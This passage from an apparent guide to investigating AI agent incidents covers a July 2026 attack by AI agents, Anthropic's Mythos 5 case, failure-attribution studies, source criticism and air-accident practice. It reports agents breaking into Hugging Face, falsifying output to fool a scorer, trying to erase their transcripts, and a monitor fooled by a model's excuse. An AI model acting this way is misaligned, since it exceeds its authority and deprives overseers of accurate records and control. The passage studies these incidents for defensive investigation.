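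About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team could not rule out that the model misled them to protect other agents. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any. A simpler explanation for the known errors is that the model tends to adopt the viewpoint of whatever it reads. The errors don't show which explanation is right, but either tendency would make the summaries too charitable to the agents. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans came from sweeps by GPT-5.6 Sol, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that agents broke into Hugging Face, which the company's own logs confirm.

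### When an excuse persuades the monitor

Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested whether its monitoring would have caught its own 2026 incidents. One set of monitors reads a model's written reasoning afterward and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they classified it as harmless based on the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably.

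A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning sees the agent's excuse along with the evidence. Investigators could run the monitor again on the actions and tool results alone, then have a person read every transcript where the two verdicts differ. This may help, because separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only individual tool results were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 was during the incident. But hiding the reasoning removes the best evidence of motive, so the second run should supplement the first.

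### Choosing a model that can do the work

Safety filters can stop a model from analysing an attack. Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, whose filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and ran it on its own computers so the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. The analysis took hours instead of days. Wijk and colleagues also ran into filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without cybersecurity filters.

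Choosing GLM-5.2 had another advantage, though Hugging Face could not have known it. The model came from a different developer than the models behind the attack, so it was not reading transcripts of its own actions. However, the disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, and the speed of the analysis does not show that it was accurate.

### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

Investigators often want to know both what happened in a run and where it went wrong. Researchers call it failure attribution when a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step at fault.

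*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers tested GPT-4o with several methods. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the responsible step was right 14.2% of the time. The model identified the agent more accurately when given the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when shown the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

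Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of the same dataset in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On the harder logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step 39.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Wijk and colleagues relied on, scored 57.1% for agents and 25.0% for steps. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 failures, which would give the 39.3% a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 59%.

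A model may also have information that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small model, while it read the shorter logs. The classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the model's own best answers. But some of that gain may come from the labelled examples used to train the classifier, which the model had not seen.

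The highest score comes from errors that researchers inserted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to recognise faulty steps from their words and fragments of words. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with inserted errors, but in only 27.1% and 37.5% of runs in two collections of natural failures. Longer runs do not fully explain the drop, since runs in the second natural collection averaged about nine steps, compared with six for the inserted errors. The program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

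Most of these runs are short compared with a real incident. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original mistake. In one, an agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the cost of two nights, and later checks corrected a different sum but not this one.

| Test | Right agent or role, best result | Exact step, best result |
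|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, harder logs, 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Inserted errors | about 85% | 90.9% |
| Long natural failures, all 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Long natural failures, sample of 200 | 64.5% | 31.5% |

People also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators independently labelled the same long failure, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites other studies arguing that asking for a single step is often the wrong question. In the earlier example of the disk-cleaning agent, one person could blame the plan the agent wrote at step 40, another the deletion at step 60, and a third the user's vague instruction. An AI model that picks one of these has not necessarily misread the log.

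The same paper warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. If mistakes in a dataset tend to occur near the end, a program can score well just by guessing late steps. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent software it had not trained on, it found 49.0% of the inserted errors, while always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%.

An investigator should therefore treat a model's answer as a suggestion about where to look. A shortlist is more useful than a single answer. In the second natural collection, the program's top three choices included the labelled step 77.8% of the time. Investigators can then change each candidate step and rerun the agent from there to test whether that step mattered.

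### Correcting a count for classifier errors

A sweep that asks whether an agent did a particular thing is usually easier than failure attribution, but its count will still be wrong if the classifier makes mistakes. Investigators can correct the count if they know two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of innocent transcripts that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of transcripts containing the behavior, then:

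flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a sweep of 1,300 transcripts flags 8% of them, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97:

true share = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77 ≈ 6.5%

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
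| Agent did it | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Agent did not | 36 | 1,179 | 1,215 |
| Total | 104 | 1,196 | 1,300 |

The corrected total is close to the original, but about a third of the flagged transcripts were flagged wrongly, and 17 that should have been flagged are missing. Anyone who quoted a flagged transcript without checking it would have about a one in three chance of accusing an agent of something it didn't do.

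Small errors in the specificity can also change the estimate considerably. If investigators measured the specificity on 200 innocent transcripts and found six false alarms, its 95% interval would run from about 93.6% to 98.9%. The true share could then be from about 2% to 9%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

When a behavior is rare, people should read every transcript the classifier flags. A classifier with a specificity of 0.97 would produce about 39 false alarms in 1,300 transcripts, which would far outnumber the handful of agents that considered warning a human. Reading the flagged transcripts removes the false alarms but does not recover the cases the classifier missed. Wijk and colleagues had no measured sensitivity, so they could give only a minimum for the number of transcripts with falsified output.

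The formula can't correct for a vague definition. The team's final sweep found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, so both figures could be correct under their own definitions.

### Checking an AI reader

Planting invented cases measures a classifier's sensitivity, just as it can test a search of an archive. The planted cases should include subtle ones, and nobody should have used them to improve the prompt. Even then, the measured sensitivity will probably be too high, because the RecordRoute results suggest that inserted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. Real cases that people found by other means, such as the falsified output in PHASEONE10841's transcript, are a harder test.

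Using two models from different developers helps catch errors that only one of them makes. If each misses 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If the same persuasive excuse fools both, the figure could still be close to 20%. Using a second developer's model also makes it less likely that the reader is protecting copies of itself. A company may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

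People must also label transcripts, and they should not see the classifier's verdict first, since it could influence theirs. Their sample must include transcripts that the classifier did not flag. In the example above, only 17 of the 1,196 unflagged transcripts are guilty, so a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. A sample of several hundred would be safer. Two people should label some of the same transcripts, because their disagreements show how clear the definition is.

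Finally, an analysis agent should support each claim with an exact quotation and its location. A program can then confirm that the words exist, which easily catches invented evidence, and a person can read the surrounding text. Checking quotations does little to catch errors of interpretation. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues added automatic checks of a model's answers and the evidence it cited, the share of usable answers rose from 89% to 97%, but the checks changed whether the model had found the right step in only three of 200 cases. The words "isolated diagnostics" would also pass such a check because the agent under investigation did write them, and someone would have to open the code change to find out that they were false.

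## How should conflicting accounts be weighed against each other?

Accounts may still disagree after investigators have checked every log, interview and quotation. Historians developed a method for this problem in the nineteenth century, called source criticism. Its rules help them judge where a source comes from, what it depends on and how far to believe it. Most of the rules also work for investigating AI agents, though a few are poorly suited to it.

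### Remains and testimony

Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889), a German handbook of historical method, divides sources into remains and tradition. Remains are whatever an event leaves behind directly, such as a grave or a bill of sale. Tradition, which writers in English often call testimony, has passed through someone's perception, as a chronicle has. Later historians often distinguish the two by intent, since people give testimony to inform others about an event but leave remains without meaning to inform anyone.

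The French historian Marc Bloch wrote in *The Historian's Craft* (1949) that historians had come to rely more and more on evidence that people left unintentionally. A general who wants posterity to admire him can lie in his memoirs, but he probably won't falsify an order for boots to mislead future historians. Bloch accepted that such documents can also be false, but he thought people seldom falsified them to deceive later readers.

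The distinction works for agent incidents, but not neatly.

| Source | Closest category | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's network log | Remains, because a program writes it automatically | Engineers decided in advance which events to include |
| Chain of thought | Remains of the model's work on the task | It also contains claims about the world, and the model may expect a reader |
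| Agent's summary | Testimony, often second-hand | The agent may remember nothing and have only a log to work from |
| Company's report | Testimony that quotes some remains | Many people contribute, with different evidence and interests |

The chain of thought is the hardest record to classify as remains or testimony. The July agents falsified tool output because they expected a scorer to read it, but they don't seem to have expected anyone to read their reasoning. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The search relied on an AI model and may have missed some cases. Still, the result is a reason to treat these agents' reasoning as closer to remains than to testimony.

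That makes deliberate deception less likely, but the reasoning can still be mistaken or self-deceiving. Mythos 5, for example, persuaded itself on poor grounds that its targets were simulated.

### Authenticity, time, dependence and bias

Langlois and Seignobos divided source criticism into external and internal criticism in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). In external criticism, the historian establishes whether a document is genuine, who produced it and whether they copied it from another. In internal criticism, the historian considers what the author meant, and whether the author was sincere and could have known the facts. Howell and Prevenier still ask much the same questions in their textbook *From Reliable Sources* (2001).

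A genuine document can be wrong, so investigators should judge its authenticity and its truth separately. Anyone could post under any name on the July agents' message board, and on the morning of 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. About half an hour later, an agent posted a public key, a code that lets readers check whether a message comes from the holder of the matching secret key. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that the secret key's holder wrote a message, but not that the message is true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so investigators should check signatures themselves.

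For reports based on stored logs, the amount of evidence the writers had matters more than how soon they wrote. Historians usually prefer accounts written soon after an event because memories fade. That rule suits engineers' recollections, but it suits log-based reports much less well because logs don't fade. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, the earliest public account of the July attack, it could not name the model. Wijk and colleagues began with only about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries, and they revised their report substantially as they received more.

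The easiest problem to overlook is that accounts may not be independent. Langlois and Seignobos warned that several documents may all go back to one person's observation, in which case they count as one. Bloch added that very close agreement can be suspicious, since two people who saw the same battle rarely describe it in the same words. An error shared by two accounts is an especially good sign of copying.

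The published accounts of the July attack depend on each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's late-July reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, and OpenAI commented on their drafts. OpenAI also used their investigation in its own technical report, which they did not see before it was published. If all three accounts agree on a technical detail, an investigator should therefore check how many of them had separate evidence for it.

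Each of these authors also had something to lose. OpenAI had lawyers working on its response, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week it published. Hugging Face had customers to reassure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future. They write that these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions.

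Bias is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to discard an account. A biased author's admissions can be very credible. For example, OpenAI had little reason to invent early warnings that its own staff failed to act on.

Some false statements come from routine rather than self-interest. Langlois and Seignobos noted that officials who have to follow a set form may record an irregular meeting as regular, giving the wrong hour or list of attendees. An agent instructed to end every task with a completed checklist might likewise tick "tests passed" without having run any tests.

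### When a missing log entry shows that nothing happened

To argue from silence is to infer that something did not happen because a source doesn't mention it. Such arguments can be badly wrong. Pliny the Younger wrote two detailed letters about the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE, and neither names Pompeii or Herculaneum among the places it destroyed.

Langlois and Seignobos accepted the argument from silence in two situations: when the author meant to record every fact of a certain kind and knew all of them, or when the fact was so important to the author's picture of events that the author could not have left it out. They also pointed out that a document mentioning the fact may have been lost.

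Bloch gives an example of an omission that counts as evidence. The French general Marbot wrote in his memoirs that he crossed the flooded Danube one night in May 1809 to capture Austrian soldiers. Other records contradict the story, including letters showing that the flood had not yet begun. When Marbot asked for a promotion a few weeks later, he listed his achievements but did not mention the crossing. It would have helped his request, so the omission is strong evidence against the story.

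*The Argument from Silence* (McGrew, 2014) uses probabilities to analyse arguments that an event did not happen because a source does not mention it. The strength of such an argument depends on how much more likely the silence is if the event did not happen than if it did. Silence is nearly certain if the event did not happen, so the strength depends mainly on how likely the source was to omit an event that did happen. People easily underestimate that likelihood.

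For a log, that probability follows from the two conditions that the system recorded the event and that the entry survived:

chance of a missing entry if the event happened = 1 − (chance of recording × chance of survival)

Suppose investigators want to know whether an agent opened a payroll file, and they find no entry. The percentages here are invented.

| Log | Chance of recording | Chance of survival | Chance of no entry if the agent opened the file | Odds against the agent having opened it, from the silence alone |
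|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested file log, copied to another machine | 99% | 99% | 2% | about 50 to 1 |
| Log that often skips file access | 70% | 99% | 31% | about 3 to 1 |
| Log in a container that may have been reset | 99% | 50% | about 50% | about 2 to 1 |

The silence of the tested log is strong evidence, but the other two only make the event somewhat less likely. (The calculation also assumes that investigators would have found the entry if it existed.)

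If several reported events are missing from a log, that can be stronger evidence against the report than if only one is missing. If an agent opened five files and the log independently misses 30% of file openings, it would miss all five only about 0.2% of the time. But if someone had switched logging off, the log would miss every opening, so five missing entries would be no stronger evidence than one.

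An event can also affect whether the record of it survives. Some July agents wanted to trigger a container reset to erase the part of their transcripts where they had seen the flag. The investigators found no successful attempt, but this is weak evidence that none succeeded, because a successful reset would have erased the evidence of it.

The message board is more informative because its messages survived resets. Agents put a lot of effort into causing resets and regularly reported their failures on the board. An agent that had succeeded would probably have told the others, which is the second situation that Langlois and Seignobos described. For this reason, Wijk and colleagues are fairly confident that no agent succeeded by 13 July, but not about the days afterwards, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

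OpenAI makes a similar argument about a poisoned software image. Agents had made Artifactory store their own image under a trusted name, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other task downloaded or ran it. How much this proves depends on whether Artifactory logged every download, and whether those logs stayed intact after agents gained administrator rights over it. If a download would also have left a trace on the receiving machine, searching the machines that could have downloaded the image would be a better test.

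### Counting each witness once

Suppose a company's table of invoices disappears one afternoon. Either a coding agent deleted it or an old clean-up script did. Investigators have three pieces of evidence:

- **The database log** contains a command from the agent's account at 14:05 to delete the table. They would expect this entry 80% of the time if the agent was responsible, but only 4% of the time if the script was, because the script occasionally runs under the agent's account.
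- **The agent's summary**, written that evening after the agent had read the log, states: "I deleted the invoices table at 14:05."
- **The operator**, who has seen neither the log nor the summary, remembers a delete command on the agent's screen that afternoon. Investigators would expect this memory 60% of the time if the agent deleted the table, and 20% if the script did, because the agent often deletes temporary tables.

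The log entry is 80/4 = 20 times as likely if the agent did it as if it didn't. The operator's memory also favours that version, by 60/20 = 3 to 1.

The summary needs more care. By itself it would also favour the agent's guilt by about 20 to 1, because the agent took its statement from the log. An investigator who had lost the log could use that figure. An investigator who has the log must instead ask how likely the summary is given what the log contains:

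combined odds = (log) × (summary, given the log) × (operator, given both)

An agent that has read this log would write much the same sentence whoever deleted the table. If it does so 95% of the time in either case, the summary's contribution is 95/95 = 1:

20 × 1 × 3 = 60 to 1

Counting the summary as independent evidence would give 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 to 1. How much this mistake matters depends on how likely each version was before anyone looked at the evidence. If the company has many such scripts and the agent rarely touches this database, the agent may have been an unlikely cause from the start.

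| Starting odds that the agent did it | Probability using 60 to 1 | Probability using 1,200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 86% | 99.2% |
| 1 to 100 | 37.5% | 92% |

If the agent was initially very unlikely to be responsible, the correct calculation still gives the script a higher probability, but counting the same evidence twice makes the agent look almost certainly responsible.

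If the operator had read the agent's summary before the interview, the odds could fall from 60 to 1 to not much more than 20 to 1. The summary would add evidence if it contained a checkable detail that was not in the log. For example, the agent might write that a project file contained an instruction to delete the table, and investigators might then find that file.

The calculation compares only the two versions that the investigators thought of. An intruder with the agent's password would have left the same log entry, so investigators would need other evidence to distinguish the agent from an intruder, such as a record of where the command came from.

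### Are the numbers just guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows the true percentages in a case like this. Multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements, and an investigator who has already chosen a culprit can easily adjust the guesses to support that choice.

Investigators can measure some of these numbers. If the script ran under the agent's account in 20 of its last 500 runs, 4% is a reasonable estimate of how often that happens. For the other numbers, they can give a range. Suppose they think the log entry favors the claim that the agent deleted the table by between 10 to 1 and 40 to 1, and the operator's memory favors it by between 1.5 to 1 and 5 to 1. Multiplying these gives a range of 15 to 1 to 200 to 1. With starting odds of 1 to 10, the probability that the agent deleted the table is between 60% and 95%. Investigators can therefore say that the agent probably deleted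 the table, but not that it almost certainly did.

Writing down the calculation, even with rough numbers, also exposes double counting. Treating a copy of the log as independent evidence squares the weight given to the log. An investigator makes the same mistake without numbers by writing that "the log, the agent and the operator all confirm the deletion" when the agent and the operator are only repeating the log, and readers will find that harder to notice.

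The objection is stronger when there is no sensible way to estimate the probabilities. For example, there are too few similar cases to estimate how often hundreds of cooperating agents would attack a company for one reason rather than another. A numerical weight would add nothing there, but an investigator can still work out which accounts depend on each other and what each author could observe.

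### Four disagreements about the July 2026 incident

The main accounts of the July attack differ on why the agents attacked, how many there were, when the incident began and when anyone noticed.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Stealing test solutions | Finding solutions, and passing the grader | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Number of agents | "A swarm" in its first account, "the agent" in its second | Many, from several test runs | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack |
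| Start | First recovered action on 9 July | 8 July, with earlier activity from 20 April | First runs on 7 July, main message board on 8 July |
| Detection | Its own AI-assisted monitoring, before 16 July | Alert on 19 July, with earlier warning signs | Not examined |

Accounts can differ because one of them is wrong, because their writers saw different parts of the event, or because later evidence replaced an earlier conclusion. All three happened here to some degree.

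Hugging Face's logs could not establish motive, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might well download the same files. The company's conclusion was a reasonable inference, but better evidence has partly replaced it.

Although OpenAI had the transcripts, its technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But its blog post from the same day adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because they were worried about the grader. Wijk and colleagues hold a similar view. In their sample of 100 agents, the analysis agent classed the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60, and as finding solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30. The team thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

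Part of the disagreement comes from the word "solution", which can mean the flag or a working method for getting it. Most of the agents already had the flag, so only a working method could still have helped them. Many were confident that no such method existed for their task, so their main goal was more plausibly information about the scorer.

The 700 agents also did not share a single plan. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers hoped that old logs "could have novel exploration", and another important organiser hoped to find a way to replace the program it was supposed to break into. The claim that the agents attacked to steal flags is therefore out of date. OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues differ mainly in emphasis, and the transcripts support the emphasis on the scorer somewhat better.

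News coverage can make the finding sound more certain than it is. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as stating outright that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. In their report, they wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this. The quotation comes from the same investigators and rests on the same evidence, so it should not count as extra support, and the report's more cautious wording is better.

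Wijk and colleagues' figure for the number of agents is clearly better than anything in Hugging Face's accounts, because they had a separate transcript for each agent. Hugging Face had no good way to tell the agents apart, so it didn't give a count. Its first account describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, while its later summary, which Schneier quotes, refers throughout to "the agent".

Their figure of 700 still depends on which agents are counted. It includes agents that only did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords. A count of agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers would presumably be lower. Other large numbers in the accounts measure different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but most never joined the board, and Hugging Face's "tens of thousands" refers to actions rather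 than agents.

Most of the conflicting start dates refer to different events. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, and another left the first message there on 12 May. The tests that led to the attack began on 7 July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Any of these could be called the start, so an investigator should name the event as well as the date.

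The difference over when the message board began looks more like a contradiction. OpenAI dates the first message board entry after Artifactory's rebuild to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to 23:00. OpenAI seems to have dated the first directory, and Wijk and colleagues the first message. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that founded the board sent its first message about seven hours after discovering that it could create directories, which puts the discovery at about 16:00. OpenAI is less likely to have dated an earlier board, which existed by 17:00, because that board's users communicated by requesting web pages with made-up names, whereas OpenAI's entry specifies the command for creating a directory.

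Hugging Face's first recovered action, at 02:28 on 9 July, came from the logs of the outside sandbox that the agents used as a base, but OpenAI dates the first code the agents ran in that sandbox to 08:30, six hours later. Both times can be correct if the early actions were ordinary submissions to the hacking test that the sandbox was running. Hugging Face did find such submissions in the logs, and by 03:32 agents were already sharing instructions for breaking into the sandbox. Someone with access to the logs could check this by looking up the 02:28 entry.

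Hugging Face, whose servers were attacked, noticed the attack first. OpenAI dates its own discovery to the alert of 19 July, while Axios reports that the company had warning signs weeks earlier. Both accounts are true, because they refer to different kinds of detection. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July. The attack had not happened yet, so the staff involved could not have detected it, but they had noticed behaviour that later made it possible.

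An account that begins with the alert of 19 July correctly states when OpenAI discovered its role but leaves out the warnings its staff had already seen. Nearly all the public evidence for those earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. The warnings it admits to are believable because they reflect badly on it, but there may have been others.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have". Both publications give the same facts, so the difference is one of judgement. The blog post's wording is the larger admission, and an investigator looking into responsibility should ask who chose each word and why.

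Willison's timeline, written in early August, agrees with the technical report about 19 and 20 July, but it does not independently confirm those dates because it is based on OpenAI's own account. The timeline lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, but the report dates it to 17 July. The report is the better source for this date because OpenAI was describing its own action.

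The accounts seem to genuinely contradict each other on a smaller detail, the number of working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found and posted to the board at about 09:40 on 10 July. OpenAI says 14, and Wijk and colleagues say two. Both are describing the same event, since they quote the same line from the agent's reasoning. 14 is more likely to be right, because OpenAI still had all the records when it wrote its report, while Wijk and colleagues added at least part of this passage after leaving OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gives 14 in both of its publications, but the second isn't additional evidence because both came from the same investigation. The agent's message on the board should show which number is correct.

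## What can be learned from transport accident investigation?

The agent's message on the board should show whether it posted 14 credentials or two, but OpenAI decides who may read it. Air accident investigators have a legal right to such evidence. They have also spent decades learning to work with companies that may be at fault without letting those companies write the conclusions.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may send representatives. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads investigations in the United States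 and also investigates serious rail, road, ship and pipeline accidents.

### How an air accident investigation works

1. **Secure the evidence.** The airline must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own records. It may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.
2. **Form specialist groups.** An investigator-in-charge sets up groups for subjects such as engines, weather, air traffic control and human performance. An NTSB employee leads each one.
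3. **Admit the companies as parties.** The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union can join the groups if they have useful technical knowledge. They may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and controls what becomes public during the investigation.
4. **Align the recorders.** One recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and another stores sound from the cockpit. Investigators match their clocks through events that appear in both.
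5. **Publish the facts separately.** Each group writes a factual report, which the NTSB puts in a public file called the docket. The analysis comes later, in the final report.
6. **State a probable cause.** The board's five members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the safety recommendations.

Investigators can use radio calls to align the recorders. Suppose the flight data show a pilot pressing the radio button at second 500, the call begins at second 1,740 of the cockpit recording, and the control tower's tape puts the call at 14:20:10. An alarm at second 1,752 of the cockpit recording would then have sounded at 14:20:22, and investigators could check second 512 of the flight data to see what the aircraft was doing.

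Separating facts from analysis makes an error easier to correct. Anthropic's July report on Mythos 5 described what the model did, including an upload to PyPI, and explained why. Six weeks later the company withdrew the explanation, but the description of the upload remained useful.

The party system gives investigators access to people who understand the machine, and the NTSB can exclude a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

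### Why investigators avoid assigning blame

According to Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A mechanic who may have left a panel loose has good reason to stay silent if telling investigators could lead to prison, and the same mistake could then bring down another aircraft.

US law supports this aim by barring lawyers from using the NTSB's final report in a suit for damages, though they may use the groups' factual reports. It also generally bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, though not a transcript of it. Under Annex 13, witness statements should stay confidential unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

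The US system for reporting near misses offers more protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. This protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Many pilots use the system, which suggests they trust it, but the number of reports can't show what pilots leave out of them.

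Police and courts can still investigate the same event, so a witness has less protection than the phrase "no blame" suggests. Investigators should explain the limits of that protection before an interview.

AI companies have the same reasons to stay silent. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report would show which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. That information could help other developers prevent the next incident, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

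### TWA 800 and the streak of light

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island about twelve minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Many witnesses described a streak of light before a fireball, and some believed they had seen a missile.

The FBI suspected a crime and interviewed the witnesses first. Its agents wrote summaries instead of word-for-word records and did not ask witnesses to check them. According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2000, the questions suggested to agents included "How long did the missile fly?" That question could easily have led a witness who had seen only a light to believe it was a missile.

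The NTSB later reviewed 736 witness accounts, of which 258 mentioned a streak of light. Both recorders had stopped when the explosion occurred, so investigators reconstructed the rest of the flight from radar data, the position of the wreckage and simulations. They concluded that the nose broke off within seconds and the rest of the aircraft flew on, burning and at first climbing. From the shore, this could have looked like a rising streak of light.

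Most of the accounts fitted the computed path. The exceptions included accounts from 38 witnesses who described a streak that rose vertically or almost vertically, and from 18 who reported that it started at the surface or the horizon.

The NTSB also worked out what a missile attack would have looked like, partly by observing test launches in Florida. A witness to the whole event would have seen a light climb steeply for about eight seconds and vanish for up to seven, then a slower light for about 30 seconds before it fell as a fireball. No account described this whole sequence. That is only moderate evidence against a missile, because few people would have watched from the beginning. The wreckage was stronger evidence, because investigators recovered more than 95% of the aircraft and found no sign of a missile strike.

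Sound takes about 44 seconds to travel 15 kilometres, so a witness at that distance who looked up on hearing the explosion could not have seen what caused it.

The NTSB was sure that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, but less sure what had ignited it. It judged that the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage through the fuel gauge wiring. Critics asked the NTSB to reconsider in 2013, and it refused in 2014.

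Investigators of an agent incident could likewise give each part of a finding its own level of confidence. For example, they could be certain that an agent deleted a table but only fairly confident that a vague instruction led it to do so. They can also check engineers' recollections against a reconstructed timeline, though some honest accounts may not match it.

### What Uber's software recorded

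On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Tempe's police chief watched the car's video and told a newspaper that the crash would have been hard to avoid. The NTSB analysed the system's own data with Uber's help and found evidence that the crash would have been easier to avoid than he had said.

| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
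|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | "Other" object, not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; the software began a one-second delay before any braking |
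| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg about 110 metres away. Each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next, so it kept losing the information that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking.

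A simpler log might have recorded only that the system detected an object at 5.6 seconds and began to slow at 0.2. Investigators would then have known that it reacted late, but not why. The intermediate steps matter for an AI agent too, since a log of its commands alone won't show what it read before acting.

The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that neither of the phones in the car was in use before the crash. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a television programme had been playing on one of them. Vasquez's lawyers later argued that Vasquez had only been listening to it. The Hulu records could not distinguish watching from listening, but video from inside the car showed Vasquez repeatedly looking down.

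The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A court had to decide whether a person had broken the law, whereas the NTSB could recommend changes to Uber's management and to how governments oversee such tests.

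### The missing Tesla data

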